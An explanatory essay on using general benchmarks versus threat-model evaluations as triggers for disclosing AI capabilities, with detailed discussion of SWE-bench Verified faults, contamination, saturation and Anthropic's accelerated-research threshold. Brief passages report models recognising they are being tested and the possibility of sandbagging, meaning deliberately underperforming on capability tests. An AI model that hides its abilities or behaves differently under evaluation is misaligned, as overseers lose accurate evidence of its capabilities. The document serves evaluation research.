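# General benchmark gains versus threat-model evaluations as triggers for disclosing AI capabilities

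## What a disclosure trigger is and how to judge one

A disclosure trigger is a condition that, once met, obliges the developer of an AI system to tell someone outside the development team about a capability. The developer may be a company, or a single national or international project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. A trigger might be a score above 80% on a programming test, or a finding that novices complete a laboratory exercise twice as often with the AI's help as without it. The programming test measures broad ability, and a higher score may or may not affect anyone's safety, whereas the laboratory exercise is designed around a particular way harm could occur. Which kind of measure gives better warning of the changes that matter is largely an empirical question, and the model releases of 2024 to 2026 provide a fair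 amount of evidence.

Disclosure triggers derive from companies' own safety policies. AI developers began publishing these policies in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, compares twelve of them. Most contain if-then commitments. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes these as promises that if a model has some capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that the developer will accept delay if they are not. A disclosure trigger also depends on a model's capabilities, but it requires the developer to report them rather than add safeguards or delay. Telling a regulator is far less burdensome than delaying a product, so a disclosure rule can rely on weaker evidence than a rule that halts development.

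The notice can go to three audiences: project leaders, regulators and the public. Project leaders decide whether to continue training, tighten security or hold back a release. Regulators need the notice because developers can have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, and because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test. The public includes software maintainers and DNA suppliers, who may need to take precautions, but also would-be attackers.

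*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that setting a limit on estimated risk in advance helps ensure that people act on a result and stops them from rationalizing the level of risk they prefer. It also concedes that a fixed limit gives firms a motive to produce low estimates. Both points also apply when the condition for disclosure is a limit on capability.

### From a threat model to a decision

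A general benchmark is a standard test of broad ability, such as programming, mathematics or general knowledge, that isn't designed around a particular danger. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about and what the AI would contribute. A threat-model evaluation tests whether an AI can perform the steps in that account. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires safeguards, reporting or a pause. Company policies use capability thresholds more than any other kind, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Capability is more directly related to harm than the amount of computation used in training, and it is easier to measure than risk.

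As a harmless example, suppose a university sets statistics projects for students to do at home, and fears that AI will let students who know no statistics pass. Its threat model has four steps: frame a question, choose the right analysis, run it, and explain the result. Teachers think untrained students usually fail at choosing the analysis. So the university recruits forty students who have never taken the subject, gives each a fresh data set and a day, and lets a random half use the AI. Thirteen of the twenty with the AI reach the pass mark, compared with three of the twenty without it. The uplift, which is how much better people do the task with the AI than with the resources they already had, is therefore 50 percentage points. The university had committed in advance to informing the examinations board if the uplift exceeded 30 points, so it tells the board.

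With forty students, the margin of error is about 26 points either way, so the true uplift could be as low as 24 points. The university has to decide before it sees the data whether to use the best estimate or the bottom of the range. A general benchmark, such as a bank of textbook questions on which the AI's score had risen from 70% to 85%, would have shown an improvement sooner and at almost no cost, but nobody could have used it to work out how many untrained students would pass.

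Real procedures follow the same chain with more stages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common methods. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is weaker throughout, testing can usually stop. A bottleneck assessment tests the model on the skill that experts think holds attackers back, as the choice of analysis holds back the students. A threat simulation has people attempt a large part of the sequence, with and without the model. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before it but requires more money and expert time. General benchmarks therefore already serve as a cheap first screen in danger testing.

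Some researchers also link the score to the expected harm. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* starts with an estimate of the risk without AI, uses expert judgments of how a given benchmark result would change each step of a scenario, and combines the steps into a probability of damage above a set sum. This link is probably the least reliable in the chain, because it depends on expert opinion about events with little precedent.

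### Three families of danger

Biological uplift is help that makes people better able to produce and use biological weapons. The Anthropic policy in METR's comparison sets its threshold at significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's policy measures this help against the tools available in 2021. Keeping that baseline fixed prevents each new model from looking like only a small step beyond the last.

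Cyber-offence is the use of AI to automate or strengthen attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure. Testers give a model separate hacking puzzles or place it in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where they can watch how far its attack gets.

Autonomous replication is an AI copying itself to other computers and keeping the copies running without human help, which may include earning money to pay for them. Fewer developers test for it. Of the twelve policies, only the one from Magic, a company that builds coding models, names it among the threats it covers.

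### Why a test gives only a lower bound

In all three families of tests, completing a task under fair conditions shows that a model can do it, but failing does not show that it cannot, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and further training to get the best performance a model can give in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends it in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* as a guard against underestimating models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation behind it describes only a testing set-up. It cites work by METR in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain tasks much more than changing the model version did.

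The clearest recent measurements concern how much computation a model may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* counts this in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On one cyber range, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The leading models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A disclosure trigger set at eight hours would therefore be met with the larger budget but not the smaller, even though the models were the same.

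The 14-hour estimate probably involves extrapolation, because the longest of AISI's cyber tasks took 12 hours when AISI described them in May 2026. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were already solving nearly all the longest tasks, so the upper limit of their ability was not measured. Extra computation also doesn't always help. On a healthcare benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual compute budget, and AISI suspects that the gains come mainly where a model can check its own work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a flat curve may reflect either a real limit or a test protocol that gave the model no productive way to use more computation.

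Models can also recognise tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being tested that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, considered the results unreliable as evidence of the model's alignment. Apollo was testing behaviour, but a model that recognises a test of ability could deliberately underperform on it, which evaluators call sandbagging.

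Successful results also need careful interpretation. The model may have seen the answers in its training data (contamination), and causing harm in the real world takes more than passing a controlled test.

For years developers avoided the asymmetry by using easy tests. A model that cannot answer exam questions on a subject is unlikely to guide a novice through the practical work. Karnofsky observes that these tests reassure only while models are weak, because passing one doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. He proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run, such as having the model coach an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, but there would be no practical way to find out, and he thinks the developer should act on the strong possibility of danger.

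In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). They added safeguards as a precaution. Such cases make the wording of a trigger important. A trigger that requires tests to show the capability will miss cases, but one that applies whenever tests cannot rule it out will produce false alarms, and more of them as models become too capable for the tests. METR (2024) took the cautious side with its example protocol for testing autonomy, which it offered only as a conservative early warning.

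### How far testing can trail ability

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, turn the lower bound into a small mathematical model. Put all dangers on one scale from 0 to 10. The AI has a true level on that scale, which nobody sees, and the testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected the ability. Tests above the true level always fail. Below it, each stretch of the scale has a test sensitivity r, the rate at which tests there pick up an ability that the AI does have. The chance of missing a threshold crossing altogether is then

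P(miss) = exp(−A)

where A is the area under r between the threshold and the AI's true level. More sensitive tests, or more ground covered past the threshold, make A larger and a miss less likely.

Consider an example in which the threshold is 5, ability climbs one unit per time step up to 10, and one set of tests is a quarter as sensitive as the other. Rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit fit the published figures. The strong set detects the crossing half a step late on average. The weak set detects it about one and a half steps late, and its chance of missing the crossing entirely is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If nobody builds good tests for levels above 6, so that sensitivity there drops to 0.1 in both sets, A for the weak set falls from 2.5 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and its chance of a complete miss rises to about 40%. The strong set, which almost never missed before, now misses about one time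 in ten.

Surprisingly, the damage comes from losing tests that were all well above the threshold. If the tests at 5.5 miss a crossing, a test at 8 can still detect it, provided someone has written one. Tests that high are the hardest to build, and a developer in a commercial race has the least time for them. AISI's token budgets seem to create this problem in practice, since a tight cap cuts off the longest tasks first and so makes the tests at the top of the scale less sensitive. Moving all the effort above the threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because testers then can't tell when a model is approaching it. Bova and colleagues advise splitting the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

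Their numbers are illustrative. The model assumes there are no false positives, so it cannot be used to weigh misses against false alarms, and it puts very different dangers on one scale. They found it hard to infer sensitivity rates from real evaluations, and they concede the assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

### What separates a good trigger from a bad one

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is the nearest precedent for a set of criteria. Heim and Koessler compared possible regulatory metrics on how closely each tracks risk and the developer's costs, how easy it is to measure and to evade, how early it is available, and whether outsiders can verify it. They preferred training compute, the total computation spent on training, as a first filter. They judged that capability tests track risk more closely but do worse on measurement, evasion, timing and verification.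 Seven properties matter for a duty to disclose capabilities, and they overlap considerably with that list.

The first two are errors. A miss occurs when a change that the developer should have disclosed does not set off the trigger. A false alarm occurs when a change that nobody needed to hear about does set it off. Lowering a threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Counting either requires hindsight, which is least reliable when precautions work. A dangerous capability that a warning helped to contain causes no harm, so the warning can look like a false alarm afterwards.

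Lead time is the time between a trigger going off and the capability becoming widely available or causing harm. It is often short. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are 3 to 12 months behind the leading models. If a trigger goes off only when a closed model reaches the market, the lead time may be no longer than that lag. Automated benchmarks run quickly, but a study with human participants can take up much of that time.

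Outsiders need access and skill to check the result. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark. Heim and Koessler warn that confirming a capability claim may require repeating the evaluation, and that regulators may lack the expertise to do so.

They also describe how developers could game a capability test, either by choosing which tests to run or by building a model that does badly on the test but keeps the skill. Developers have some reason not to understate their results on general benchmarks, because high scores help sell products, but they have no comparable reason to want a high score on a test of weapons knowledge.

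Cost affects how often anyone runs a test and who can afford to comply. AISI expects that the most informative evaluations may be expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks. It warns that small startups might give up on launching products if they can't manage even a light audit.

The last property is whether the developer can safely publish the result. A developer can post a programming score on its website, but detailed results from a biological test could show an attacker where the AI is most useful. Heim and Koessler add that publishing even ordinary capability data might expose a company's technical progress to its rivals. One trigger may therefore need three notices. Project leadership would get the full results, the regulator would get the results and methods, and the public might learn only that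 a model has crossed a named threshold.

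## SWE-bench Verified and the limits of a single benchmark

The simplest disclosure trigger is a fixed score on one well-known test. From late 2024 to early 2026, the obvious candidate was SWE-bench Verified, a general programming benchmark whose results developers routinely published with new models. OpenAI, which released the test in August 2024, also tracked progress in programming under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

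SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, the model receives the text and the project's code as it stood before a human programmer fixed it, and must find and change the relevant files. Two sets of automatic checks, hidden from the model, then run on the result. The first set, which failed on the old code, tests whether the fix works, and the second, which passed on the old code, tests whether the fix broke anything else. The score is the percentage of issues for which every check passes. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs and reviews benchmarks, 93 software developers screened the issues to remove unclear or unfair ones.

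Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first, then more slowly as they approached 100%. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review*, a secondary source that relies on developers' own figures, lists successive results for Anthropic's Claude models: 33.4%, 49.0%, 62.3%, 80.9%, 87.6%, 88.6% and 93.9%. The first three steps added between 13 and 19 points each, and none of the later ones added more than 7. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 then scored 95.0% in June 2026. Some of a rise can come from changes in testing rather than better models. When Epoch AI upgraded its own test software and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly.

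### OpenAI's case for dropping the test

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on its own benchmark that same month. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. OpenAI selected 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

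They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. The most common fault, in 35.5%, was a test that required one particular implementation and so rejected correct fixes. One problem could be solved only by creating a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue did not describe.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole test. Still, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are unfair, and a model that solved all the fair problems and no others would score about 84%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

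Claude Fable 5's 95.0% is well above 84% and leaves only about 25 problems unsolved, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of those passes may be good guesses, since a model that knows a project's naming conventions might choose the expected function name. Memory is the other explanation, and OpenAI found signs of it in its own models first. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter. The hidden checks required that parameter, but the issue did not clearly ask for it.

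OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the test in training, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to their scores.

### Saturation

Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which leading models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. A standard way to describe it is the logistic curve, which gives the chance p that a model solves a problem:

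p = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and p is 50% when they are equal. If a model at that point gains one unit of ability, p rises to 73%. For a model that already scores 95%, the same gain raises p only to 98%. On a test of 500 equally difficult problems, the model that started at 50% solves about 115 more than before, and the one that started at 95% solves about 15 more. Near the ceiling, chance alone can make two scores differ by around 2 points, so a real gain of one unit is barely distinguishable from chance.

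Faulty problems make this worse because they lower the ceiling. On the ordinary curve, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% that OpenAI considered slow is a gain of about 0.35 units. If the true ceiling was 84%, it is a gain of about 1.2 units, more than three times as much. The calculation is rough, since leading models do pass some of the faulty problems, but it suggests that a good part of the apparent slowdown came from the test.

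Harder tests still showed large differences between models at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a more demanding test of the same type, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and Fable 5 scored 80.3%. On FrontierCode, a newer test with stricter grading, the score more than doubled, from 13.4% for Opus 4.8 to 29.3% for Fable 5.

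A disclosure trigger based on a saturated benchmark misses advances in capability. Suppose a developer must notify a regulator whenever a model beats the last reported one by more than 5 points. After a report of 95.0%, no later model could set off the trigger, however capable it was. If the trigger were instead a fixed score of 80%, every leading model would meet it after the first one did, so the regulator couldn't use it to tell which models were significant advances.

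### Contamination

The classic way to detect contamination is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

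A drop in scores means little if the new problems are harder, so most of the work went into matching their difficulty to GSM8k's. The writers followed GSM8k's distribution of solution steps, and the researchers discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched. People shown four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained too early for their data to include GSM8k scored about the same on both sets.

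Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. Models that were more likely to generate the old questions word for word also tended to have larger drops. But the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues lean towards thinking that these models had learned to do the arithmetic, whether or not they had seen the questions. Even Phi-2, with a 6% drop, solved more than half of the new problems, so contamination may exaggerate an ability that is real.

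In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, since writing new ones, each with a large body of code around it, would be expensive. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, and reordered and rewrote code without changing its behavior. The four models' solve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points after the disguise. In a separate experiment, they revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without the code. For each model, experts judged that on more than 65% of the problems it recalled details it had not yet been shown, and on more than 18% it recalled the fix itself or the checks.

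To check whether the disguise had simply made the work harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to problems that dated from after the models' release. The models solved as many of these as they did without the disguise, though with more steps, so familiarity probably caused the original drop. But familiarity with a famous project is different from having memorised the answer, and a programmer who knows a project well is more useful on it. Several of the four models were also small and cheap, so the figures may not apply to the leading models of the day.

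More recent evidence is worse for some developers and reassuring for others. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tests four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each received a few solved examples and a question, and could keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write out other questions and answers from the same tests, reproducing 80.1% of GSM8k. When the researchers gave no credit for any question a model had recited, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first of the four to last. This penalty is severe, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. But two of the other models lost less than 2 points, so a regulator could not correct for contamination by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

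Contamination causes false alarms. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats a comparison on 89 programming tasks, in their original form and with small changes to the requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the changed versions. A trigger set at 80% would go off on the original tasks, although the model could not do similar work at that level. Some of the gap may exist because the changed tasks are harder, which this comparison, unlike Chen and colleagues', doesn't rule out. Still, these distortions are as large as the gains a trigger would have to detect between recent Claude models on SWE-bench Verified.

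The two faults can also combine. Contamination inflates a score, which leaves less room below the ceiling. If that score becomes the baseline for the next comparison, it can hide a real improvement in the next model, so contamination can cause a miss as well.

### Replacing the benchmark

The usual reply is that old tests should be replaced with new ones, whose questions are harder and not yet in anyone's training data. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, two of Epoch AI's benchmark specialists argue that saturation is less alarming than it looks and that AI can speed up the making of new tests. OpenAI adds that current models help find faulty problems at a scale that was once impractical.

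In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the first replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The leading score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. This time some checks were also too lenient, so incomplete fixes could pass. A trigger based on this test could therefore have relied on scores that were too high or too low.

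Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, shows similar turnover. Its makers released version 3.0 because models had saturated many of the earlier tasks, and the best models initially scored about 34% on it. Version 4.0 has already followed. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that on 9 of 63 tasks in version 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned requirements that appeared only in the hidden checks, while its predecessor did so on 1. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are approximate, but they suggest that a new version offers little protection against contamination.

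FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, is a more careful attempt. It tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers built the tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. FrontierCode grades correctness, the quality of the model's own tests, style and whether the change stays within scope. Failing any essential criterion gives a score of zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that for version 1.1, Cognition also gave zero to runs in which a model looked up the solution online.

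The first version came out in June 2026, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced it in October. The new tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more essential criteria. Cognition ran the same eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
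| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Replacing the benchmark reduced saturation here. The eight models score within 11 points of one another on the old version and are spread over 28 points on the new one. The old scores were around 50%, where, according to the logistic curve, a test should separate models best. But the curve assumes that all problems are equally difficult. If a test consists largely of tasks that nearly all these models can do and tasks that none of them can, their scores will bunch in the middle of the scale. A benchmark can therefore stop separating models long before their scores approach 100%.

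The evidence on contamination is thinner. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project adopted, which should make a memorised fix less useful. But outsiders have had little time to examine the test. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info" and SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release, and SWE-Bench Pro was audited only after scores had reached 80%. A policy of always using the newest benchmark means relying on each one when its faults are least known.

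Replacing a benchmark also creates a problem for triggers. Three of the eight models would have met a 50% threshold on version 1.1, but none of them meets it on version 2.0. Whoever administers the trigger therefore has to set a new threshold for each version. A developer that could choose between versions would have a reason to prefer the harder one, since its models would be less likely to trigger disclosure.

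The headroom on FrontierCode 2.0 is unlikely to last either. Thirteen days after the benchmark appeared, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 49.1% on it. Leading scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 7 points a month, and at that rate the leading score on FrontierCode 2.0 would pass 90% in roughly six months. Tests designed around a danger can saturate too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

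Regular replacement is still better than keeping a worn-out test, provided that the old and new versions overlap. By running the same models on both, as Cognition did, a regulator can estimate which score on the new test corresponds to the old threshold. The estimate will be imprecise when the models rank differently on the two tests, as when SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. Indices that combine many benchmarks link dozens of tests in this way, so a flaw in any one test affects them less.

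## The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's accelerated-research threshold

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score of general ability that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. In 2026, Anthropic used its own version of the index to help judge whether AI was speeding up AI research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. This is probably the clearest case so far of a general measure being used as a disclosure trigger.

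### Putting models and tests on one scale

The method gives each model m an ability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic curve again, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single problem. The slope allows for tests whose problems vary in difficulty. If the problems are all about equally hard, α_b is large and scores shoot up once models reach that level. If they range from easy to very hard, α_b is small and scores climb slowly.

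Nobody can observe abilities, difficulties or slopes directly, only scores. The method can still estimate them because different models have taken some of the same tests. Here is an invented example with two models and three tests, in which every slope is 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0:

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 27% | not run |
| Model B | not run | 73% | 12% |

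On the curve, a score of 88% means that a model is 2 units above the test, so A's ability is 2. A's 27% on the middle test puts A 1 unit below it, so that test's difficulty is 3. B's 73% on the same test puts B 1 unit above it, at 4. B's 12% on the hard test puts that test 2 units above B, at 6. Model A never took the hard test, but A is 4 units below it and would probably score about 2%.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Real scores never match predictions exactly, so they used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because so few scores place a model only roughly on the scale. The fit uses no release dates or training compute figures, so the steady rise in ability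 it finds over time comes from the scores themselves.

The benchmark scores don't determine the units of ability and difficulty. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every ability and difficulty. To set the scale, Ho and colleagues gave one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's public index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. An index score of 150 means nothing by itself, but the ratio between two rates of progress is the same in any units.

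This is one reason to base a trigger on the index's rate of growth instead of a fixed score. Another is that Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. A model could therefore cross a fixed threshold months after its release.

### Why the index outlasts its benchmarks

Saturated benchmarks are still useful for placing older models on the index's scale, and those models' results on harder benchmarks are then used to place the harder benchmarks. A new benchmark can be added whenever enough models have taken both it and some of the others, and the index has no maximum. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

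They also checked the index against time horizons METR had measured. Models' scores on the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons worse than always guessing the average.

The index needs a supply of hard tests because it can't precisely place a new model that is too capable for nearly all of them. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, since few models do well on them yet.

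### Detecting a change in pace

Ho and colleagues test whether progress has sped up by plotting the ability of models that were the best in the world at release against their release dates. They fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, using a computer to find the breakpoint that gives the best fit. They measure acceleration as the later slope divided by the earlier one, and count it as detected if this ratio exceeds a value set in advance.

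They tested this on simulated data where they knew the true answer. With moderate noise, and all models speeding up together, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the acceleration made little difference.

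When the simulated progress was perfectly steady, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If progress sped up in one period out of five and the method detected every acceleration, 100 periods would produce 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so two alarms in five would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which people then investigate with other evidence.

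On real data, the method put a breakpoint in April 2024. The leading models gained 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. METR's work on time horizons points to a similar change in 2024, when the doubling time seems to have fallen from seven months to four. Ho and colleagues connect the faster progress with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the fitted breakpoint falls several months before those models spread, so either the date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress. Ho and colleagues had set their threshold at a twofold acceleration, so a disclosure rule with the same threshold would have narrowly missed the change.

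### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a similar calculation in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model better known for its hacking ability. In the system card, the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous leading model.

Anthropic's version of the index covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page in a set of online notes on the card. Few results connected the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so nobody could compare Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch AI's. The day after publishing the card, Anthropic reworded the card's section on the index to distinguish its version from the public one.

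Anthropic split the trend at an earlier model and compared the slopes on either side. *Overview*, from the same notes, reports an acceleration of 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on which model marked the split. The trend steepened wherever Anthropic placed the split, but how much it steepened was very uncertain. A late split leaves few models in the second segment, so one strong release can largely determine its slope.

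Most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain. A steeper slope also shows that progress has sped up without showing the cause, and Anthropic's judgement depended on both. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by human researchers and concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. A trigger that depended only on a doubled slope would have gone off for some choices of breakpoint and not for others.

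### The threshold from July to November 2026

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for accelerated research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July as having two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Because of the words "expect" and "plausibly", the company can meet the threshold without measuring a doubled rate or proving its cause.

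Anthropic had already struggled to show how much AI was contributing. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's previous risk report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the models. METR criticised its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before automating all of it.

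The August risk report kept the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on that report, says Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests, which measured whether they could do particular pieces of research work. Anthropic then needed another way to tell how much difference AI was making.

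Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (also reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

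METR published its criticism on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR also suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right. A threshold of exactly 2 is useful for making a decision, but no method described here can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

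### METR's measurement

On the same day, METR released the results of a much larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

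METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the index, which METR calls AECI. Since October 2025, AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace.

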